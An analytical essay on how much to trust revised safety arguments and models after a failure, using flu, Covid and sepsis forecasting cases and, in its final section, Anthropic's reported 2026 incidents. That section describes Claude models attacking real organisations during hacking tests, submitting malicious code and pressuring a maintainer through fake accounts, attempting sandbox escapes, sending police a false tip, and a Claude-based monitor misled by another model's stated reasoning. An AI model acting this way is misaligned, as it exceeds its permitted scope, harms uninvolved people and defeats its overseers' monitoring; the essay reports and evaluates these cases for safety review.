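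Safety arguments often end in a very small number, such as AECL's 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader shouldn't take such a number at face value. It is the probability of harm if the argument is sound, and the argument may not be. The full probability is:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

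In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument that has already failed once deserves far more doubt. Suppose the developer's revised argument gives a one in 100,000 chance that a novice will use its model for a serious break-in next year. A reviewer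 starts with a probability of 0.8 that the argument is sound, and thinks there is a 2% chance of such a break-in if it isn't.

| | Risk if sound | Probability sound | Risk if unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001% | 0.80 | 2% | 0.401% |
| Stated risk is 100 times lower | 0.00001% | 0.80 | 2% | 0.400% |
| Argument is more likely to be sound | 0.001% | 0.95 | 2% | 0.101% |
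| A backstop limits the harm | 0.001% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 0.041% |

The overall risk is about one in 250, or 400 times the stated risk. Making the stated risk a hundred times smaller would change the overall risk almost not at all, so recalculating it after a failure is wasted effort. It is more useful to give reasons for thinking the argument sound, or to add a protection that works even if the argument is unsound, such as the hardware circuit that AECL finally fitted to the Therac-25.

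Ord and colleagues discuss a revised safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, physicists estimated that the chance of its creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. They reasoned partly that similar collisions happen throughout space without destroying stars or planets. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

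Finding the mistake led to a risk estimate 2,000 times lower, but it did not make the collider itself any safer. The new argument could be wrong too, since it relied on a model of how fast planets form, among other things. If it had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster in that case was only one in a million, the overall risk was a thousand times the new figure. Particle physicists have given even lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

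One objection is that doubt about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but when the stated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

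A more serious difficulty is that we usually have to guess how large the risk is if the argument is unsound, as Ord and colleagues admit. For colliders, there is hardly any basis even for a guess. For most other systems there is some evidence, because people have often used them after accepting bad safety arguments. We can compare the Therac-25's overdoses with the Therac-20's blown fuses, for example.

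Authors can also reduce the doubt by offering a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.04, compared with 0.2 for one argument alone. Two arguments by the same overworked team are unlikely to have independent errors.

### After a repair has failed

When a repair fails, the next one deserves less trust, because the failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked or that the team is less capable. A reviewer can estimate how much less by treating their background knowledge as a small record of past repairs, say four that worked and one that failed. This is called a Beta(4,1) prior, and it gives the first repair a 4/5 (0.80) probability of working. If that repair fails, the record becomes four successes and two failures, and the probability for the next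 repair drops to 4/6 (0.67). After two failed repairs it is 4/7 (0.57), and after three it is 4/8 (0.50). Successes are added to the record in the same way and raise the probability.

An and colleagues' data can be used to check this rule. They report the share of bugs that took one fix, two fixes, three fixes and so on, which is enough to calculate how often each attempt was the last one needed.

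| | First fix | Second fix, if the first failed | Third fix, if the second failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| Eclipse JDT Core | 73% | 67% | 57% |
| Eclipse Platform SWT | 74% | 65% | 51% |
| Mozilla | 76% | 57% | 48% |
| Netbeans | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| WebKit | 90% | 80% | 71% |

In all five projects, success becomes less likely with each attempt, by roughly as much as the rule predicts. Fixes planned in instalments distort the numbers, so the close match for Eclipse JDT Core is partly luck. The decline makes sense because the bugs that remain after the first fix are the harder ones.

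The rule is too harsh when an earlier failure has little bearing on the next repair. If a second accident has an unrelated cause, the first repair may not have failed at all. A new team with new methods should start nearer 0.8, although it may have inherited a hard problem. Failures can also teach people what they need to know. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, that took three fixes in three months. The first fix missed a case that its programmer had admitted, in a code comment, to not knowing how to handle. The second covered that case but broke something else, and the third worked. After the microswitch repair and the stopgap instructions failed, the rule would also have given AECL's final plan of 1987 only 0.57, even though the plan added hardware protection that both had lacked.

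A failed repair should lower trust in the next one when the failure reveals something about the people doing the repairs. Suppose four teams in five are good and get 95% of their repairs right, while the fifth is poor and gets 20% right. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of team wrote a repair should start with a 0.80 probability that it is right. If the repair fails, the team is 80% likely to be poor, and the probability that its next repair is right drops to 0.35. After a second failure, that probability drops to 0.21.

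The choice between 0.67 and 0.35 therefore depends on how much teams differ and on what the reviewer found when diagnosing the failure. The reviewer has a reason to use the lower figure if there are signs that the process was at fault, or if a second repair rests on the same assumption as the first.

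## Checking whether the revision was fitted to the failure: lessons from epidemiology

A base rate describes how repairs of a given kind typically turn out. A reviewer can learn more about a particular repair by finding out how the authors arrived at it, and especially whether they kept adjusting it until it agreed with the failure. Disease modelling is a good field for studying this because modellers publish estimates week after week, official counts arrive soon afterwards, and the makers of several well-known models revised them after public failures. Anyone can therefore compare how well a revised model fitted past counts with how well it predicted later ones.

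### Why prediction counts for more than fit

In philosophy of science, a theory predicts an observation if its authors built it without using that observation, and accommodates the observation if they used it. Most people feel that prediction counts for more. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who passes off accommodated results as predictions, and quotes the view that this is "a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". The scientist would seem to have little to gain by lying if accommodation were just as good as prediction. But philosophers disagree about why prediction would count for more, and some think it doesn't.

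John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends only on the content of each, not on whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after examining the evidence. The history of Mercury's orbit supports his view. Astronomers had known for over fifty years that the orbit departed from what Newton's theory predicted when Einstein showed, in 1915, that general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists still took this as strong evidence for the new theory.

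Einstein's theory, however, contained nothing he could have adjusted to match Mercury's orbit. People who read a safety argument seldom know how much its developer could adjust. After an accident, two developers might submit identical documents, even though one wrote a single version and the other discarded thirty that did not account for the accident. The argument's agreement with the accident is much weaker evidence in the second case. A reader who understood the system completely would probably learn nothing from this history, as a follower of Keynes could argue, but a reader with that understanding would not need a safety argument.

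Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), trace the difference to overfitting, in which a model captures noise in the data along with the real pattern. A straight line through ten scattered points will miss most of them slightly, while a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten and still be badly wrong about the eleventh. *Model Selection* states the general rule that a more complicated model fits better because it can conform to the noise. If a curve fitted to half of the data predicts the other half, it probably captured more than noise.

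On this account, accommodation is a bad method only when researchers don't guard against overfitting. Those who used all the data but penalised complexity may have done as well as those who predicted. Complexity is also an unreliable sign of overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that models can fit noisy data exactly and still generalise well. Guarding against fitting noise also doesn't help if the model has found a real pattern that later changes.

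The philosopher Roger White argued in 2003 that a successful prediction is evidence about the method behind the theory. If a theory correctly predicts something its authors didn't know, a likely explanation is that they have a reliable way of choosing theories. If they built the theory to agree with what they knew, that explains the agreement whether or not their method is any good. White's argument suits revised safety arguments because a failure often casts doubt on the process that produced the original argument. The main difficulty is that a prediction can be right by luck. If fifty teams forecast an epidemic and one of them is right, its method may be no better than the others'. A reviewer therefore needs to know about the authors' wrong predictions too. An audit of how the authors work can provide some of the same evidence directly.

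Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, judged whole series of revisions. He called a series progressive if its revisions predicted new facts and some of these predictions came true, and degenerating if they only explained away known problems. Blaming an unseen planet for the oddities in Uranus's orbit was progressive, since it led astronomers to Neptune, but doing the same for Mercury was not.

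Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so the defenders of a degenerating series can always ask for more time. Someone who has to approve or reject a system can set a deadline, but it is harder to stop authors from choosing predictions that are too easy. A prediction is useful only when it would probably fail if the revision were wrong. Suppose the developer whose model helped a customer break into a network predicts that the repaired model will refuse that customer's exact request tomorrow. The refusal would be a new fact, but almost any repair would produce it.

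### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late. Google's estimate for each week was ready about a day after the week ended.

To build the model, Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007, compared each one's weekly popularity with the CDC's figures, and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and only a few winters of data, some searches were bound to match by chance, or because they concerned something else that happens in winter. The engineers knew about this danger. Cook, Conrad and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance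 in the United States* (2011) that they held back one flu season, and that the model matched it about as well as the seasons they had used. They took this as a sign that they were not overfitting, but the held-back season was another ordinary winter outbreak.

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, started a pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that Google's model missed the first wave almost completely. Nationally, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits, compared with Google's estimate of 1.5%. In New York City it peaked at 14.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.4%. The model picked up only about 3% of the national illness above the normal level for the time of year.

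Cook and colleagues offer some explanations. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up almost half of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them during the pandemic. The virus also arrived in spring, when people may search differently.

Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009 that used data from the first months of the pandemic. It had about 160 search terms, compared with about 40 in the original (Cook and colleagues' rounded figure), and the two models shared only 11. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the revised model's search volume, up from 8%. Google also replaced its past estimates with the revised model's, which followed the spring wave closely at the national level.

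Cook and colleagues compared both models with the CDC's figures. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rose and fell exactly in step with the official figures. The error is the root mean square error, which measures how far the estimates typically missed, in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Period | Original model | Revised model | What the period tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | Correlation 0.906, error 0.6 | Correlation 0.942, error 0.5 | Mostly fit, for both models |
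| March to August 2009 | Correlation 0.290, error 0.8 | Correlation 0.945, error 0.1 | Prediction for the original, fit for the revision |
| August to December 2009 | Correlation 0.916, error 2.3 | Correlation 0.985, error 0.7 | Prediction for the original, mostly prediction for the revision |

The most striking improvement, from 0.290 to 0.945, is the weakest evidence for the revised model, because the engineers built it with data from those same months. The autumn figures are better evidence because they come mostly from weeks the engineers had not seen. In that period, the revised model's typical error was less than a third of the original's. It passed a real test, but a fairly easy one, since the autumn wave came from the same virus as the spring wave. Cook and colleagues wrote that a model built on both seasonal and pandemic flu "gives us added confidence" about future estimates.

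The revised model also did well nationally over the next two winters, which were mild. But in the winter of 2012–13, it estimated that flu-like illness had peaked at 10.6% of visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Over the whole season it estimated 2.7 times as much excess illness as the CDC recorded, and in New York City three times as much as the city recorded. *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* (Klembczyk, Jalalpour and colleagues, 2016) says the model underestimated that season. However, its data stop in 2011, and Olson and colleagues' figures show a large overestimate nationally, regionally and in New York City.

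The revised model had already put the start of the 2011–12 national flu season eight weeks too early. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also found that projecting forward from the CDC's delayed figures gave better estimates than Google's model.

Olson and colleagues think that the revision may have dealt with overfitting but left the model open to bias in the opposite direction, possibly because news coverage changed what people searched for. This is plausible because searches about flu symptoms probably respond more to flu news than searches for bronchitis do, so the change that improved the model in 2009 may have made it less accurate in 2012. Nobody outside Google could check this, because the company did not disclose the search terms.

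The choice of measure also hid the problem. Olson and colleagues report R², the square of the correlation, which can be close to 1 even when estimates are far too high every week, as long as they rise and fall at the right times. For 2012–13 it was 0.90 nationally. In spring 2009 the original model's R² was 0.91, even though it had missed nearly all the excess illness. Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.290 for roughly the same wave, but they used a slightly longer period and left out two weeks of intense media attention. A reviewer should also ask how large the errors were, which weeks the authors excluded, and why.

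The original model had a national R² of 0.91 over the period used to build it, and the revised model had 0.94 over its own. Once in use, they scored 0.64 and 0.73. The revision was a modest improvement, but its score on past data did not show how much worse it would do later. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, as Klembczyk and colleagues note, and stopped publishing new estimates in August 2015.

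### The IHME's forecasts of Covid-19 deaths

The University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) began forecasting Covid-19 deaths and hospital demand in late March 2020. Officials mentioned its forecasts at White House press conferences. Most early forecasters simulated how the virus would spread from person to person. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, the IHME's scientists thought such simulations failed to account for how people and governments would respond, so they fitted a curve to the recorded deaths instead.

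The IHME changed its model twice within ten weeks. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the dates. The IHME used the curve-fitting model until 29 April, then a hybrid of curve fitting and a transmission simulation from 4 to 26 May. On 29 May it replaced the curve-fitting part with a more flexible method, and it was still using that third model a year later.

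Each forecast came with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked the intervals for the next day's deaths in each state. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, checked forecasts up to two weeks ahead for New York State. Neither team belonged to the IHME, but the two studies are not independent, because all five people who wrote the first also worked on the second.

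| Version | States whose next-day deaths fell inside the interval | New York forecasts whose interval contained the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Original, late March to early April | 24% to 49% | 54.3% |
| Revised curve fitting, April | 74% to 100% | 74.0% |
| Hybrid, early May onwards | 45% (one day only) | 52.6% |

After the April revision, the IHME's intervals contained the true death count much more often. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports that the IHME had noticed the poor early results and updated its intervals. Marchant and colleagues found that the new intervals were much wider, while the central forecasts were no more accurate and perhaps slightly less. In New York the intervals were on the order of 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. Widening an interval makes it miss less often, even if the forecaster has learned nothing about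 the epidemic. The change was still worth making, because a planner is better off knowing that a forecast is uncertain, but it wasn't evidence that the IHME could now forecast deaths better.

The curve-fitting model had a more basic fault that wider intervals could not fix. Chin and colleagues found that in late April it forecast that New York would need no intensive-care beds for Covid-19 by mid-May. In the second half of April, more people died in most states than it predicted. The hybrid then predicted too many deaths. In its three-day-ahead forecast for 4 May, deaths fell below the interval in 71% of states.

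Over a longer period the hybrid did better. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* compared forecasts for 31 May. The last version of the curve-fitting model, released on 29 April, was wrong by 37.4% on average, and the first version of the hybrid, released on 4 May, by 16.5%. Some of the improvement must have come from the hybrid's few extra days of data and shorter period to forecast. But the paper's own model was updated over nearly the same days without a change in method, and its error fell only from 27.2% to 23.0%. Most of the IHME's improvement therefore probably came from the new model, although a comparison on a single date isn't enough to be sure.

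The third version has the longest record. In a preprint, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that its July forecasts of total deaths had a median error of 10.6% at six weeks, level with the best of the other groups, and 23.7% at twelve weeks, the lowest of any. These results need some caution because the researchers worked at the IHME and measured total deaths since the start of the pandemic. Many of those deaths came before the forecasts, which makes the percentage errors smaller. The July errors also can't be compared directly with those from March, when much less was known about the virus.

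Friedman and colleagues looked at 386 models for their comparison and admitted only seven groups. Among other requirements, each group had to have published its old forecasts with their dates. Most had not, so nobody could check whether they had been right. Keeping dated forecasts also preserves the record of what an old model got wrong. With Google Flu Trends, the revised model's better fit to the past replaced that record.

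The IHME's constant changes eventually produced a competitive model, so a critic quoted by Marchant and colleagues went too far in taking them as evidence that the model was unreliable. But because the team changed something in nearly every release, no early version built up much of a record. Reviewers in this position can keep two records, one for the current version and one for the team. By June 2020 the third version had hardly been tested, but the team had published overconfident intervals, widened them, and then published overconfident intervals again. That was a good reason to distrust the next set of intervals, whatever method produced them.

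### The Epic Sepsis Model

Revisions can also bring large improvements that hold up in new places. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold set by the hospital.

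Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients in total and found an AUC of 0.65.

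The alerts were of little use in some hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two emergency departments in Houston. Only 7.6% of alerts came within the six hours before a patient developed sepsis, and the model caught 14.7% of cases in that window. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

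Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and can be retrained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They used data collected after each system had installed version 2, while version 1 ran silently. Both versions therefore scored the same patients, which avoids the main weakness of comparing forecasts made at different stages of a pandemic.

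| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at the four health systems | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site. This time, the results were also about as good as the range Epic had given for version 2, or better. Epic gave the researchers that range in February 2025, five months before they began their analysis.

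The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculated it with the threshold set so that the model caught 60% of cases. It was low even for version 2, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, but it also flagged 163 (17%) of the other 959. Only 25 of the 188 flagged visits, or 13%, involved sepsis, even though the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82.

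The results varied widely between sites. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so Epic had partly narrowed the claim as well as improving the model.

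Version 1 probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by following the doctors. If version 2 fixed this, it should still work before doctors act. Wong and colleagues tested this by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop when they ran version 2 silently at a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

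Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues used a similar method and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours.

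The evidence suggests that version 2 ranks patients by risk better than version 1 did, but it has not yet shown that the alerts help patients, since Wong and colleagues did not study deaths or other outcomes. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. A hospital that still uses it has good reason to switch, but should test version 2 on its own patients first.

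### Looking for signs of fitting

A reviewer usually has to judge a revision before later results like these exist, but can still look for signs that it was fitted to the failure when it arrives.

One sign that a revision was fitted to the failure is that it has more adjustable parts than the original. In a statistical model, these parts are free parameters, such as the weights on Google's search terms. In a safety argument, they can be thresholds, exceptions or new categories of user. Suppose the developer responds to the break-in by training its model to refuse such requests, adding a list of forbidden topics and exempting customers it has verified as security experts. The reviewer can ask whether the developer could have written an equally convincing revision after a very different failure, such as a break-in by a verified expert. If so, the revision's agreement with the actual failure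 is poor evidence that the revision is right.

The number of versions the authors tried matters for the same reason. Suppose a correct revision would certainly account for a known failure, and a wrong one has a 10% chance of doing so by luck. If the authors tried only one version and it worked, that is fairly strong evidence for it, because a correct version was ten times as likely to work as a wrong one. If they were prepared to try twenty, there is an 88% chance that at least one would work even if all twenty were wrong, assuming their chances are independent. Success is then almost no evidence that the chosen version is correct. Authors should therefore keep a list of the versions they rejected and submit it with the one they chose.

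The reviewer should also run the revised version on cases that the old one handled correctly, and look for errors in the opposite direction. Google's model went from missing a pandemic to overestimating flu in an ordinary winter, and the IHME's went from predicting too few deaths to predicting too many. The developer's repaired model might now refuse to help a company's own staff test their network. Passing this check shows only that the repair did no obvious damage, since the people who made it knew about the old cases too.

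Finally, the developer should write down at least one new prediction before anyone has the result, a practice called preregistration. The prediction should differ from what the old version would have predicted. The test conditions should not be too close to those of the original failure, so a test built from the break-in itself would not be enough. For example, the developer might predict that novices using methods published after the repair will succeed in fewer than 2% of attempts on networks the model has not seen. If the developer can't name any result that would count against the revision, the reviewer should give the revision no credit for explaining the break-in.

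## Judging revised evaluations and risk reports for AI models

Forecasters of flu and Covid-19 could compare each revised forecasting model with the next official count. Nobody publishes such a count for AI models, so developers judge a repaired AI model mainly by evaluations. After a failure, they often revise the evaluations too, because the old ones gave no warning. A reviewer must then judge a new model and a new test together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did much of this in public between July and October 2026.

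### How Anthropic's account of its incidents changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. In each of the Anthropic tests, Claude had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the models attacked real systems as if they belonged to the exercise.

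Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It blamed the software and arrangements for running the tests more than any tendency of the models to act against their developers' wishes. Its two main reasons were that the models had mostly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated, and that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still cited the newest model's behaviour as a ground for "cautious optimism".

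Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of the three models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm followed. The incident was strong evidence against the July explanation because AISI had switched internet access on deliberately, so a misconfiguration could not explain the behaviour.

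By 31 August Anthropic had changed its mind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer reassessment, which calls the two problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims were "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

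Experiments had undermined both reasons for the July account. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from its incident, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed a moment just before it committed to its most harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when it received an explicit message that the system was on the public internet.

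The newest model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally stopped, though its restraint had seemed promising in July. Each replay covered at most ten further actions, so the model might have stopped later, but Anthropic concedes that the original outcome may have been lucky.

The July account therefore failed mainly because of its reasoning. Anthropic had inferred what the models believed from what they wrote, and had inferred a hopeful pattern from a single event. One of the account's inputs was also wrong, because Anthropic's search had missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to examine.

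Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like.

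Claude may also have blind spots when it reviews other Claude models. In a separate check, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor the actions and their results without the written reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

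Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, adds milder cases. Claude models worked around restrictions on data and on their own browsing tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic rated these cases "significantly less severe" than the earlier incidents, so they do not contradict its September statement that it had found nothing else as bad. At least one of them is also not evidence about the repairs Anthropic made in August, because it happened before them. On 18 July, before the first report, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was discovered on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

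The false tip does raise doubts about Anthropic's view in September that the behaviour behind the incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Claude sent the tip during a test in which it made up and performed example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The tip looks like recklessness on a task that had nothing to do with hacking, although a test on random pages isn't quite ordinary use and a false tip is much less serious than a break-in.

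Anthropic found most of these errors itself and published them, which is a good sign about its process. But it published its first explanation a week after the search began, and that explanation held up for only a month. Readers should treat similarly quick explanations from any company as provisional.

### Tests rebuilt from known incidents

Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its testing before release. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its standard tests, including an exercise of that kind on a simulated internet and a set of programming and data tasks that Claude cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The table gives Anthropic's results for eight models,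 roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the contrast in the hacking exercise between Mythos 5, at 82%, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at about 30%. But the three oldest models scored between 21% and 27%. The newer models have come back to roughly the level of the old ones without improving on it, although the old ones may have scored well partly because they were less able to carry out an attack. The sandbox results are more encouraging, since they fall steadily among the newest models and the tasks are less like the original incidents.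 (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test too, but its own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

Comparing other models with the one that failed also exaggerates progress, because almost any model will look better on cases chosen for another model's failures. Anthropic's replays show this effect. Researchers replayed transcripts from just before the harmful actions and counted how often each of nine models declined to go ahead. Mythos 5 did worst on its own transcript, declining about 23% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did worst on its own, at about 17%. On the internal research model's transcript, the two oldest models declined about 85% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 75%, and Opus 5 almost never.

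Opus 4.7's score of 22% in the hacking exercise points to a gap in the test. The model scored better than Opus 5 even though it attacked a real company in four separate runs, probably because its fault was different. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, whereas in every harmful run of the rebuilt exercise the model being tested believed that something about the situation was fake. The exercise seems to detect the fault Mythos 5 had, so a future model with Opus 4.7's fault could do well on it.

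The scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are still better evidence than later models' scores will be. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents, and it attributes the improvement to training changes made for other reasons, so it is unlikely to have tuned these two models to the new exercise. But it will know the exercise well when it trains the next models. The exercise is also impossible within the rules, and Anthropic is expanding a kind of training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. A later model could therefore score better by learning to stop in such exercises, without becoming more careful elsewhere.

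The third scenario is a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident, and none of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The eight models' results are therefore more meaningful, because the scenario can detect at least one kind of bad model.

An experiment on Mythos 5 gives stronger evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic took a copy saved partway through training and trained it again with more alignment tasks, which teach a model to respect limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The retrained model and the finished Mythos 5 started from the same copy, so comparing them is fairer than comparing models trained months apart.

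The same inquiry showed how little Anthropic could learn from its old tests. Before release, Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early alignment tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, but is now reasonably confident that leaving out the alignment tasks was a mistake.

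### What a model's suspicion does to its score

During the real incident, Mythos 5 wrongly called its environment a simulation. The rebuilt exercise was entirely simulated, so a model that called it a simulation was right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in the exercise only when they had written that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and regards a harmful run as less worrying if there were clear signs that it was a test. It also says the percentages are probably too high, because the AI system that ran the exercise was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

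A simulation contains no real systems, so it cannot directly measure how often a model mistakes a real system for a fake one, which is what matters outside the test.

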